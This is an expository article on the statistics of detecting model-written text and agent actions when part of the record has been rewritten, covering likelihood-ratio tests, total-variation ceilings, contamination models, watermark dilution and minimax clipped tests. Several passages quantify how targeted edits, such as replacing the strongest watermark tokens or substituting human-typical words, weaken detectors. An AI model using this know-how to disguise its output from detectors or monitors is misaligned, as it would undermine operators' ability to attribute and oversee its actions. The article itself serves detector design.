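# How Much Rewriting Defeats a Detector of Model-Generated Text or Behaviour

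## What does a detector of model-generated text or actions decide, and how is its power measured?

A detector of model-generated text decides, from the finished text alone, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Teachers want to know this about essays, and social media companies about accounts. The same problem arises with AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as calling a tool, when an operator needs to work out from a log which system acted.

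People may also edit a model's draft. If someone changes a fifth of the words, the resulting record is partly the model's and partly theirs. Robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when part of the data is corrupt, deals with how large the edited fraction must be before detection becomes impossible, and how far a longer record can make up for the editing. The answers build on the simpler case of an unedited record.

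### A test between two sources

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a number, converts the numbers to probabilities, uses them to draw one token and adds it to the text (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*). Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a text, given the tokens before it, gives the probability that the model would write that text. Statisticians also treat human writing as a probability distribution over texts, although nobody can write that distribution down.

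A detector gives each record a score and attributes the record to the model if the score exceeds a threshold. The null hypothesis is that the record did not come from the model, and the alternative is that it did. The false-positive rate, α, is the share of human records that the detector wrongly attributes to the model. Power is the share of model-generated records that it catches, and equals 1 − β, where β is the share it misses. Lowering the threshold raises both α and power, so a power figure means little without the false-positive rate.

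The probability that a flagged essay came from a model depends on the share of essays that are model-generated, as well as on the detector's power and false-positive rate. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the example of a detector with 95% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If 1% of 10,000 essays are model-generated, the detector flags about 95 of those and about 495 human essays, so 16% of the flagged essays are model-generated. If half the essays are model-generated, that figure rises to 95%.

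Word-probability detectors run a language model over the text and score it by how predictable each token is, which requires no cooperation from whoever generated the text. A text watermark requires the developer to use a secret key to bias the model's choice of tokens, and a holder of the key can later check for that bias. A watermark for agents similarly uses a key to bias the choice between actions, so the detector scores decisions in a log. The designer of a watermark can calculate its false-positive rate in advance, whereas the user of a word-probability detector must estimate the rate from samples of human writing.

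Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, tested seven word-probability scores on unedited text. They gave three language models the first 30 tokens, approximately, of human encyclopaedia passages, news articles and stories, collected continuations of about 220 tokens, and aimed for a false-positive rate of 5%. "Surprise" in the table is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scoring model gave to the token that occurred.

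| Score | What it computes over the text | Power on unedited text |
|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood | Average log probability of the tokens | 62.6% |
| Rank | Average position of each token in the model's ordered list of candidates | 70.7% |
| Log rank | Average logarithm of that position | 67.0% |
| Log-likelihood–log-rank ratio | Average surprise divided by average log rank | 71.2% |
| Entropy | Average uncertainty of the model's predictions | 23.4% |
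| Entropy gap | Average surprise minus average uncertainty | 91.6% |
| Binoculars | Average surprise under one model, divided by a cross-entropy between two models | 92.0% |

These figures do not carry over to other text, because power depends on both the detector and the pair of sources it has to tell apart. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, ran Binoculars with the same pair of scoring models on 200-token passages and found a power of 59%, again at a nominal 5%. Their passages came from chat-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral, while Li and colleagues used other generators and kinds of text.

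### A language of three words

To illustrate the remaining quantities, suppose a language has only the words A, B and C. The human source produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each word is independent of the words before it.

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability under the model divided by its probability under the human source. It is 1.2 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C, so an A is weak evidence for the model, a B is no evidence either way, and a C is stronger evidence for a human. Ratios of independent words multiply, so their logarithms add. Each A contributes +0.182, each B 0 and each C −0.693. A ten-word text with six As, three Bs and one C scores about +0.40, and one with five As, three Bs and two Cs scores about −0.47.

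When both sources are known, no test has more power at the same false-positive rate than one that flags the texts with the highest likelihood ratios. This result is called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Each text that a detector flags adds its human probability to the false-positive rate and its model probability to the power. The likelihood ratio is therefore the power gained per unit of false-positive rate, so the best test flags texts in descending order of the ratio until it reaches the false-positive limit. With one word and a limit of 0.5, flagging A gives a power of 0.6, while flagging B and C gives the same false-positive rate but a power of 0.4.

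Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two sources. It ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with no text in common. For a single word, TV is 0.1, which is the difference in the probability that the word is A. A detector's power can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV, because "the detector flags this record" is itself an event. Schnell expresses the same limit as an average error. If both sources are equally likely beforehand, the smallest possible average error is (1 − TV)/2, which is 45% for one word, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

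The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average log likelihood ratio that describes how evidence accumulates with length. In the toy language, averaging the logarithm of human probability over model probability across human text gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.047 per word. Inverting the ratio and averaging across model text gives about 0.040. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) show in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* that, at a fixed false-positive rate, the best test's miss rate falls roughly as exp(−n × KL), where n is the number of tokens and KL is the average across human text, here 0.047.

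The formula is only a rough approximation for short texts. At 100 words it gives a miss rate below 1%, but the best test at α = 5% misses about 10% of model texts. The formula describes how fast the miss rate eventually falls as texts get longer, and it leaves out slower-changing factors that matter at the length of a paragraph.

Varshney and colleagues also connect the rate to the quality of the model. Developers commonly judge a language model by its cross-entropy, the average surprise of human text under the model. KL is the cross-entropy minus a constant that depends only on the human source, so a model that predicts human text better has a lower KL and is harder to detect.

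### The ceiling on any detector

In 2023 this last point became central to a dispute over whether detection has a future. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved an upper bound on the AUROC of every detector. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots power against false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random model text scores higher than a random human text, counting ties as half, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

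The proof takes a few lines. At every threshold, power is at most α + TV, and it is also at most 1. The curve therefore lies on or below a line that starts at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees, reaches 1 when α = 1 − TV, and stays flat from there. The unit square has area 1, and the part above this line is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle gives

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

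At TV = 0.1, the ceiling on AUROC is 0.595. The best detector for a single word of the toy language has an AUROC of 0.565, because its ROC curve touches the line only for false-positive rates between 0.5 and 0.8. Sadasivan and colleagues show that some pairs of sources do reach the ceiling, but their construction needs a model that assigns some probability to texts no human would write.

At low false-positive rates, the limit on a detector's power is stricter than the AUROC suggests. A detector can catch 90% of model texts while flagging 1% of human texts only if the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is at least 0.89. If the TV is 0.1, power at the same false-positive rate is at most 11%.

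The bound is mathematically proven and undisputed, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on total variation distance (TV) shrinking as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this premise in two experiments. They first trained small neural networks on an artificial language with three-token texts, where they could compute TV exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the source. They then compared web pages with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model family that OpenAI released in 2019. There are far too many possible texts to estimate TV directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated distance fell with model size at every sequence length they tried. But grouping tokens can hide differences, so the texts themselves could be far apart even when the group sequences are close. The results are consistent with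 the premise but don't establish it for full-length prose.

### The reply from length

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but give the detector many samples, such as the posts from a Twitter account. If the total variation distance (TV) between the human and machine sources is δ > 0 for one post, the TV for a set of n independent posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

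A counting argument shows why. By the definition of TV, there is a set of texts that contains a machine-written text with probability p + δ and a human-written one with probability p. A detector can count how many of the n samples fall in that set and flag the account if the share exceeds p + δ/2. Either kind of error requires the count to differ from its average by at least nδ/2, which by a standard inequality has probability at most exp(−nδ²/2). The TV between the two collections of n samples is therefore at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2). Chakraborty and colleagues use this bound to derive a required number of samples proportional to (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − target AUROC)). Halving δ quadruples that number, but any δ above zero suffices if there are enough samples.

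In the toy language, this test counts As and flags a text when they make up more than 55% of the words. It ignores the evidence in how often C appears. With the likelihood-ratio test, which uses every word, TV reaches about 0.86 and the AUROC about 0.98 at 100 words.

The likelihood-ratio test does not attain the ceiling on AUROC for every pair of sources, as Chakraborty and colleagues claim in their reply. It achieves the smallest possible sum of the two error rates, 1 − TV, but this fixes only one point on the ROC curve, not the area under it, as the 0.565 for a single word shows. The error has little effect on their result, because an AUROC of at least 1/2 + TV/2 is always achievable. Using that bound changes the constant in the sample count but not the dependence on δ.

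The two results are consistent because they use TV over different objects. Sadasivan and colleagues measure it over whole passages, so their figure already includes the effect of length. Chakraborty and colleagues start from the TV of one sample and ask what happens as samples accumulate. In the toy language, the TV for one word is 0.1, which gives a detector that sees one word a ceiling of 0.595. For 100 words the TV is 0.86, and the same formula gives a ceiling of 0.99. But if the TV is 0.1 over full essays, a detector that reads one whole essay still has a ceiling of 0.595, because that TV already accounts for all the words.

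The remaining disagreement is about whether enough independent samples are available in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues object that a teacher cannot ask a student for many essays on the same assignment, and that the sentences of one document are correlated and so are not independent samples. Both objections are reasonable. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, adds that both papers assume a single known human source, whereas a university's students each write differently. If the TV between one student's writing and the model's output is at most 0.05 over a whole document, and the university caps each student's risk of false accusation at 1%, power cannot exceed 6%. More documents from that student would raise this limit, but a better detector would not.

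### What dependence does to the argument

Chakraborty and colleagues also analyze correlated sentences. They assume that a text splits into independent groups, such as topics, and that within a group each sentence leans toward the average of the earlier ones with strength r between 0 and 1. A group of c sentences adds a penalty of (c − 1)r, and the proof works only if the penalties sum to less than nδ/2.

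That condition is stricter than it looks. In a text made of ten-sentence topics, all with the same r, the penalties sum to 0.9rn, which grows in proportion to the text's length. With δ = 0.1, the guarantee requires r below about 0.056, however long the text is. The theorem therefore guarantees very little for ordinary prose, where a sentence depends heavily on its neighbours.

Other work shows that this is a weakness of one proof technique and that dependence between tokens does not by itself cancel the benefit of length. Varshney and colleagues note that the exponential decline also holds for ergodic sources, whose long-run averages converge, if a per-token divergence rate replaces the KL divergence for independent words. Li and colleagues obtain miss rates that fall exponentially when each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy,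 Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that the average surprise of a long model-written text converges to the average entropy of the model's predictions, without assuming that the source behaves the same way throughout. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error on a single text by a quantity that shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens, provided that the two sources differ by at least a minimum amount on average.

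Schnell points out that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, but that it may not reduce the error to zero. For example, if a model differed from human writers only in its opening sentence, the later sentences would not help the detector.

Where the difference does persist, dependence mostly acts as a discount on length. Janga and Zhan treat n dependent tokens as ρn independent ones, with ρ between 0 and 1, and give the minimum length for a score that averages over tokens:

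n = (1/ρ) × [(z₁₋α σ₀ + z₁₋β σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀)]².

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores per token for human and model text, σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations, and the z values are points on the normal curve (2.33 for α = 1%, 1.28 for a power of 90%). For the log likelihood ratio in the toy language, the two averages differ by about 0.088 and the standard deviations are 0.33 and 0.26, so those targets require about 160 independent words. In Janga and Zhan's simulations, where neighbouring token scores have a correlation of 0.3, ρ is about 0.54. Dividing 160 words by 0.54 would raise the requirement to nearly 300.

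They count tokens within one passage, which is often the only evidence available, while Chakraborty and colleagues count independent texts. Measurements on real detectors agree with both results in direction. On unedited Wikipedia, news and review text at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, Janga and Zhan found that the power of Binoculars rose from 10.5% at 10 tokens to 59.1% at 200. The power of log likelihood rose from 3.7% to 36.3% over the same range, so at 10 tokens it did worse than flagging 5% of texts at random. Extrapolating from 200 tokens, they estimate that log likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens for a power of 80%. This estimate is fragile because the formula assumes that per-token averages do not change with length, and in their data those averages changed a great deal.

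Chakraborty and colleagues report a similar pattern. On news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, the AUROC of OpenAI's detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the texts grew longer. The AUROC of a simple classifier rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two independent texts from the same source instead of one.

The results above are for unedited text. When Chakraborty and colleagues ran machine-written passages through a paraphrasing program, detection dropped by about 15% but still improved with length. A theorem in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) similarly shows that the number of sentences a detector needs grows with the share of the text that resembles human writing. Both results leave open whether a long enough text can outweigh any amount of editing. An editor who rewrites a fixed share of a text makes more changes as the text gets longer, so the edits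 increase along with the evidence. Whether length still helps then depends on how the rewriting changes the difference between the two sources, and especially on whether it can remove that difference entirely.

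## How is partial rewriting modelled?

Statisticians use a contamination model to find out whether rewriting can remove the difference between two sources. If P is the source of the unedited words, the model is the set of all sources P′ that an editor can produce from P with a rewriting budget of ε. A robust detector has to work against every source in that set.

### Adding, deleting and replacing

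Peter Huber proposed the best-known of these models in the 1960s. Its formula is

P′ = (1 − ε)P + εB,

where B is any source the editor likes. In terms of editing, a biased coin decides what happens to each word. With probability 1 − ε the original stays, and otherwise a word from B takes its place. The coin ignores what the original word was, so the editor cannot single out the words that look most machine-made. Every word keeps at least 1 − ε of its original probability and the editor can only add to that, which is why statisticians also call the model additive.

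Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) compare this model with two others in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*. In subtractive contamination, the editor only deletes words. Deleting other words raises the share of a word x, but the increase is limited for every x: P′(x) ≤ (1 + ε)P(x). With a budget of ε, the editor can delete up to a share ε/(1 + ε) of the words.

In total variation contamination, P′ can be any source with TV(P, P′) ≤ ε. The editor fixes a rule for how often to replace each possible word and with what, and the rule may alter up to a share ε of all words on average. At the same ε, this editor can produce every source that the other two can.

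In the three-word language, the amount of rewriting needed depends heavily on how the editing is modelled. The editor wants to change the language model's probabilities for A, B and C (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) to the human ones (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2). Under the total variation model, the editor changes one A in six to a C, which alters 10% of the words. A Huber editor has to overwrite a sixth of all words without regard to what they are, using a replacement source of 30% Bs and 70% Cs. An editor who can only delete must keep every C, half the Bs and five-twelfths of the As, and so loses half the text.

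### Whose text may be edited?

For unwatermarked text, Li and colleagues use one-sided contamination, in which only the model's text changes. The detector's false-positive rate then applies only to unaltered human writing.

Two-sided contamination allows edits to human text as well. Someone might add machine-like sentences to a student's essay to get the student accused, or the student might have accepted suggestions from a writing tool. Chen, Gao and Ren (2016), in *A general decision theory for Huber's ε-contamination model*, write the null hypothesis as (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ and the alternative as (1 − ε)P₁ + εQ. P₀ is the human source, P₁ is the model, and Q can be any source and can differ between the two hypotheses.

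The detector's task is now harder because edits can move each source toward the other. Saha and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* that under total variation contamination, the two sets of possible distributions overlap unless ε is below half of TV(P₀, P₁). Once they overlap, some edited human text and some edited model text have exactly the same distribution, and no test can separate them. The table gives the share of rewritten words at which this happens in the three-word language.

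| Editing model | Edits to model text only | Edits to both kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation: replace chosen words | 10% | 5% of each |
| Huber: overwrite words blindly | 16.7% | 9.1% of each |
| Subtractive: delete chosen words | 50% | 10% of each |

A detector that protects against false accusations therefore tolerates about half as much rewriting, and far less if the edits are deletions. Huber's test also has to be set for a particular ε, and Chen and colleagues note that nobody can estimate ε from the data when Q is unspecified. They propose a test that does not use ε, and prove that its errors shrink exponentially with length as long as ε is below half of TV(P₀, P₁).

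### Imitation and dilution

All three models let the editor aim the edits at the human source. Editing watermarked text is different because the editor does not know the secret key.

Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, study watermarks that compute a pseudorandom number from the key and the preceding m tokens, and use that number to choose the next token. The checker recomputes the numbers and scores each token. In human text, the scores follow a known distribution μ₀, whatever the words are. In watermarked text, they follow another distribution, μ₁, which depends on the model's probabilities at that point. If someone alters a token or any of the m tokens before it, the recomputed number no longer has any connection with the token, and the score goes back to μ₀. The scores of an edited text therefore follow

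(1 − λ)μ₀ + λμ₁,

where λ is the surviving fraction, the share of tokens whose signal is intact.

This has the same form as Huber's formula, but with a known distribution in place of the editor's free choice. The edits dilute the signal with noise but cannot push the scores the other way to cancel what remains. If an editor in the three-word language overwrites a sixth of the model's words with ordinary human ones, the frequency of A falls from 0.6 to 0.583, and the total variation distance per word falls from 0.1 to 0.083. The length a counting test needs is proportional to one over the square of that distance, so a text about 1.44 times as long makes up for the loss. If the editor instead draws the same sixth from the 30% B and 70% C source, the distance falls to zero and no length is enough.

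When a share ε of the tokens is edited, the fraction of signals that survives, λ, is usually smaller than 1 − ε, because changing one token can spoil its own score and the next m scores. If the edits fall independently, λ is about (1 − ε)^(m+1). With m = 4, replacing 10% of the tokens leaves about 59% of the signals.

Dilution also assumes that edits are made without regard to signal strength. Li, Ruan and colleagues tested this assumption on 400-token texts, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Replacing a random 5% of the tokens with synonyms reduced the power of an existing detection rule from 87.8% to 64.7%. Replacing the 5% of tokens that carried the strongest signal reduced it to 30.2%, but picking out those tokens requires the key, which an editor would not usually have.

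### Seeing the record first

The editors described so far are oblivious, meaning that their rule is fixed before the text exists. An adaptive editor reads the whole record before deciding what to change. In the adaptive version of total variation contamination, which statisticians call strong contamination, the editor replaces any εn of the n units. The adaptive Huber editor adds εn units to (1 − ε)n clean ones, and the adaptive subtractive editor deletes εn units.

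Li and Neykov (2023) also note in *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* that strong contamination caps the number of altered units, while under Huber's model the number is random and averages εn. For 200 tokens and ε = 20%, the Huber editor replaces 40 tokens on average, and usually between 29 and 51.

Li and colleagues take an intermediate position for unwatermarked text and let the source of replacement words depend on everything written so far, but not on what comes later. The language model then continues from the altered text. This fits a person and a model writing in turns, but it fits someone revising a finished draft less well, because the model chose each word of that draft based on the original words before it.

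### How much the choice of model matters

Vallinayagam and colleagues measure the difficulty of detection by the number of independent units a test needs to keep the sum of its two worst-case error rates at or below 10%. They assume that the detector knows both clean sources and that either kind of text may be edited. For ε up to a quarter of the distance between the sources, they prove that, up to constant factors,

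n_Huber(ε) ≤ n_TV(ε) ≤ n_Huber(2ε),

n_Sub(ε) ≤ n_TV(ε) ≤ n_Sub((2 + δ)ε),

n_Sub(ε) ≤ n_Huber(ε) ≤ n_Sub((1 + δ)ε).

δ is any fixed positive number, and the results that contain it require ε to be small enough. The constants do not depend on the two sources. Doubling the budget, or slightly more than doubling it, therefore makes the weaker editors about as damaging as the strongest.

An example with three symbols shows where the factor of 2 comes from. One source produces them with probabilities 1/2 − 10ε, 1/2 + 8ε and 2ε, and the other with probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The third symbol is rare, but it identifies the first source whenever it appears. With a budget of ε, a total variation editor can halve the symbol's frequency in the first source and add it equally often to the second, so it no longer distinguishes them. A Huber editor can hardly reduce it in the first source, so it would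 have to add about 2ε to the second, twice its budget. The length needed to tell the sources apart therefore grows as 1/ε² against the total variation editor but only as 1/ε against the Huber editor. The required length can also jump like this within a single editing model when ε changes slightly, which affects how a test should be calibrated.

The theorems do not carry over to one-sided contamination, as the same example shows. Suppose the first source is the language model and the editor changes only its text. A Huber editor can never remove the third symbol, so a single occurrence still proves that the model wrote the text. A total variation editor can remove it with a budget of 2ε. The text length required for detection then grows as 1/ε against the Huber editor and as 1/ε² against the total variation editor, and multiplying the Huber budget by a constant does not remove this difference.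 The choice of contamination model therefore matters more for a detector designed only for edited model text than the theorems imply.

Adaptivity makes even less difference in this setting. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that, again up to constant factors,

n_oblivious((1 − δ)ε) ≤ n_adaptive(ε) ≤ n_oblivious((1 + δ)ε).

The lower bound holds because an oblivious editor with a budget slightly below ε rarely alters more than εn units of a long record, so an adaptive editor can nearly always copy the result. The proof of the upper bound uses a test that limits each unit's score to a bounded range. An adaptive editor can therefore shift the total score by at most εn times the width of that range. The most damaging oblivious edits already move scores from one end of the range to the other, so reading the record first helps the editor very little.

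### When reading the record helps the editor

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a problem where adaptivity does matter. Each observation is a list of d numbers with independent normal noise of variance 1. Under the null hypothesis the mean is zero, and under the alternative it lies at least a distance s from zero in an unknown direction. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of observations needed against an oblivious editor is

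max{ √d/s², dε³/s⁴, min( d^(2/3) ε^(2/3)/s^(8/3), dε/s² ) },

and against an adaptive editor it is

max{ √d/s², dε²/s⁴ }.

With d = 100 million, s = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give about 4.6 million observations against an oblivious editor and 100 million against an adaptive one. Without editing, the figure is 1 million.

The basic test for this problem adds up all the observations and checks whether the sum is unusually long. In many dimensions, a vector chosen in advance is almost perpendicular to the sum of the clean observations, so an oblivious editor's additions barely reinforce or cancel it. An adaptive editor can see that sum and point the additions along it or against it. The separation between the two editors remains even if they can only add observations. It seems to disappear for fast algorithms, since Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that efficient tests need the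 larger number of observations against either editor.

The results differ because the detectors have different information. If both sources are known, a detector can fix the score of every possible unit in advance, which limits the effect of any edit. A detector that doesn't know the direction has to compare the observations with one another, and an editor who has read them can exploit that comparison. A detector for one language model, with a good description of human writing, is closer to the first case. One meant to recognise any model, including unfamiliar ones, looks more like the second, although nobody has derived these formulas for text.

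*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) gives a simple example of the same effect with deletions. The task is to estimate how many different items a source draws from, when all are equally likely. Against oblivious deletions, the required sample size grows roughly as the square root of the number of different items, because repeats can be used to estimate that number. An adaptive editor can delete the repeats, and the required sample size then grows roughly in proportion to the number of different items.

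They also prove that the gap is at most polynomial. Any method that works on n units against an oblivious editor also works against an adaptive one if it runs on a random subsample of a larger record. Their guarantee requires the record to grow as n⁴, so a method that uses 100 units would need a record of at least 100 million, which makes the guarantee useless for an essay.

### What the formulas leave out

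Most of these models treat a record as a row of slots whose contents may change. But editors also insert and delete words, which shifts everything after them. If someone adds one word at the start of a 200-token text, a slot-by-slot comparison finds almost every position changed. In their tests on altered text, Li and colleagues instead count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one version into the other, and divide by the length of the longer version. By this measure, the added word changes about 0.5% of the text. Some watermark designs have guarantees stated in terms of such edits. Subtractive contamination covers deletions, but only of independent units, whereas deleting a word from prose also changes the context of the words that follow.

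The formulas also leave out meaning. An editor who wants to preserve the sense of a text can replace a word only with certain others, so the worst case may be too pessimistic. Blanc and Valiant's framework can express such limits through a cost function that assigns an infinite value to forbidden changes. In the three-word language, suppose that A and B are synonyms and C has none. The editor can swap As and Bs freely but cannot alter the frequency of C, which stays at 0.1, compared with 0.2 in human text. The distance between the sources then never falls below 0.1, even if the editor changes every A and B. Writing down such a function for a real language is difficult.

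At the other extreme, an editor may rewrite everything. This is ε = 1 in Huber's formula, where nothing of the original source remains, and detection is impossible if the editor can write anything at all. A paraphrasing program, however, has its own style and is often itself a language model. On RAID, a benchmark that includes altered texts, Li and colleagues found that Binoculars still caught 80.8% of paraphrased model texts at a target false-positive rate of 5%, while log likelihood caught 27.9%. Both detectors read the same texts, so the share of changed words alone cannot explain the difference.

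## What is the best test when part of the record may have been rewritten?

The likelihood-ratio test is the best test for an unedited record, but it does not limit how much a single word can affect the score. In the three-word language, 100 words of model text score about +4.0 on average. Changing one A to a C lowers the score by 0.88, so five such changes bring an average text below zero, where it looks more human than machine-made.

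The problem is much worse when people and the model use a rare word at very different rates. Suppose the language had a fourth word, D, which people use once in 1,000 words and the model once in a million. Its likelihood ratio is 0.001, with a logarithm of −6.9, so one D cancels the average evidence from about 170 words of model text. If the model never used D, a single D would reduce the product of ratios to zero, however long the text.

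Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, proposed to limit the factor that each observation contributes. The product of likelihood ratios becomes a product of

max{c′, min{c″, p₁(x)/p₀(x)}},

where p₁(x) and p₀(x) are the probabilities of word x under the model and the human source. Ratios below c′ count as c′, and ratios above c″ count as c″. The lower limit protects against human-looking words in edited model text, and the upper limit against machine-looking words in edited human text. Huber proved that, with the right limits, no test of any kind has a better worst case against an editor who overwrites words blindly or against the stronger total variation editor.

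### From many possible sources to two

The neighbourhood of a clean source, P₀ or P₁, is the set of edited sources that a budget of ε allows. A test's error depends on which member of each neighbourhood is the true source. The minimax test has the smallest worst-case error over these possibilities. Error here can mean the miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate, or a weighted sum of the miss and false-positive rates.

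The neighbourhoods contain infinitely many sources, but a single pair, one from each, can stand in for all of them. Statisticians call it the least favourable pair, here Q₀ and Q₁. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, describe the two conditions it has to meet:

1. On Q₀ and Q₁, no test has a lower error than a certain test T.
2. T has no higher error on any other pair than it has on Q₀ and Q₁.

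By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the likelihood-ratio test T between Q₀ and Q₁ meets the first condition. If T also meets the second, it solves the minimax problem. Any other test's worst-case error is at least as large as its error on Q₀ and Q₁, which is at least as large as T's error on that pair. T's error on that pair is also its worst-case error, so no other test has a smaller one.

To find the pair, consider what the editor of model text would do. A Huber editor has a total probability of ε to add, and the most damaging choice is to add it to the words with the lowest likelihood ratio, because those words look most human. The editor raises the lowest ratio until it equals the next lowest, then raises both together, and continues until the budget runs out. An editor of human text does the opposite and adds probability to the words that look most machine-made. The resulting sources are

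q₁(x) = max{(1 − ε)p₁(x), c′(1 − ε)p₀(x)},

q₀(x) = max{(1 − ε)p₀(x), (1 − ε)p₁(x)/c″},

where c′ and c″ are the values that make each set of probabilities sum to 1. Dividing q₁ by q₀ gives the original likelihood ratio, clipped at c′ and c″. Clipping is therefore what the ordinary likelihood-ratio test becomes when it compares the least favourable pair.

If editors may overwrite 5% of either kind of text in the three-word language, the least favourable human source has probabilities 0.525, 0.285 and 0.19, and the least favourable model source has 0.57, 0.285 and 0.145. In this case, the editors add only As to human text and only Cs to model text. The ratio for A falls from 1.2 to 1.086, the ratio for C rises from 0.5 to 0.763, and the divergence per word drops from 0.047 to 0.008. Both ratios approach 1 as the budget approaches 9.1%, where the two neighbourhoods meet.

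The detector's false-positive rate must then hold for edited human writing as well as untouched human writing. Saha and Ramdas point out that Huber did not explain how to set the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate. Their version of the test includes a way to set it, even for records that are still growing.

### Why the same pair works at every length

It is not obvious that one pair should be the worst for every threshold and every length of text. The reason is that Q₁ makes low scores as likely as they can be, at every level at once. Take any value t between c′ and c″. However the editor chooses the replacement words, the probability that a word of edited model text has a ratio of t or less is at most

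(1 − ε) × P₁(ratio ≤ t) + ε,

with equality if every replacement word has a ratio that low. Under Q₁, all the replacements go to words at the bottom of the clipped range, so equality holds for every t.

Each word from any other edited source can therefore be paired with a word from Q₁ that scores no higher. Adding up the scores preserves this order, so a whole text from Q₁ also scores no higher than the text it is paired with. This means Q₁ produces the highest miss rate at every threshold and every length, and by the same argument, Q₀ produces the highest false-positive rate. Fauß and colleagues add that dependence between words cannot make the worst case worse, as long as each word's distribution, given the earlier words, stays within the neighbourhood. Under that condition, an editor gains nothing by choosing replacements based on the earlier words.

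Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, identified the property of a neighbourhood that makes this possible. For any event A, let v(A) be the highest probability that any source in the neighbourhood gives to A. The requirement is that, for all events A and B,

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

A function v with this property is a 2-alternating capacity. The inequality means that extending an event adds less to its worst-case probability when the event is already large. One source can then be the worst for a series of nested events, such as "the score is below 1" and "the score is below 2", as a test with an adjustable threshold requires. Huber and Strassen also proved that the condition is, in a certain sense, necessary.

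Huber and total variation neighbourhoods both satisfy the condition. So do deletion neighbourhoods, where v(A) is the smaller of (1 + ε)P(A) and 1, although Vallinayagam and colleagues were the first to give explicit formulas for their least favourable pair. Neighbourhoods that contain every source within a given KL divergence of the clean one generally do not satisfy it. Their least favourable pair can change with the threshold and the length of the record. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that the standard guarantees for such neighbourhoods hold only in the limit of long records.

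### A tenth of the words rewritten

Now suppose the editor can change only model text and overwrites 10% of the words. The human source stays at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The surviving model words contribute 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, which leaves 0.1 for the editor to distribute.

Relative to human text, the ratios before any addition are 1.08 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.45 for C. Raising C to the level of B takes 0.09 of the 0.1. The last 0.01 goes to B and C together and lifts both to 0.92. The least favourable model source is therefore

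(0.54, 0.276, 0.184),

and 94% of the replacement words are Cs, with Bs making up the rest.

The clipped test gives each A a score of +0.077 and each B or C a score of −0.083. B used to be neutral but now counts slightly against the model, because the editor overwrites some Bs and puts back fewer. The ratio has no upper limit because nobody has added machine-like words to the human text. Li and colleagues' test for unwatermarked text uses the same one-sided clipping, with a separate score for each of several possible human sources.

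The divergence per word falls from about 0.047 to 0.0032, roughly a fifteenth of its original value. Rewriting 10% of the text therefore removes far more than 10% of the evidence. The table shows approximately how many words each test needs for a false-positive rate of 1% and a power of 90%, using a normal approximation. In the last column, the editor chooses the replacements that most weaken the test in that row.

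| Test | Unedited model text | 10% replaced by ordinary human words | 10% replaced in the worst way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood ratio | 160 | 200 | 7,050 |
| Clipped likelihood ratio | 320 | 400 | 2,030 |

Clipping doubles the required length when the text is unedited or when the edits look like ordinary human writing. It helps only when the replacements favour words that are the strongest evidence against the model having written the text. Whether the minimax test is worth the extra length therefore depends on how likely such edits are.

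The clipped test's protection matters more when the editor can change more of the text. If the editor replaces 11.9% of the words with Cs, edited model text has the same average score as human text under the ordinary test, so no threshold can separate the two at any length. The clipped test keeps working until the editor can change 16.7% of the words, at which point edited model text can have exactly the same distribution as human text.

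The worst replacements are ordinary words, so a filter for strange or misspelled words would not remove them. Fauß and colleagues likewise found, in an example with normally distributed data, that the most harmful contamination lay within the range of the clean observations and imitated the other hypothesis. In estimation problems, by contrast, the usual danger is a few enormous values.

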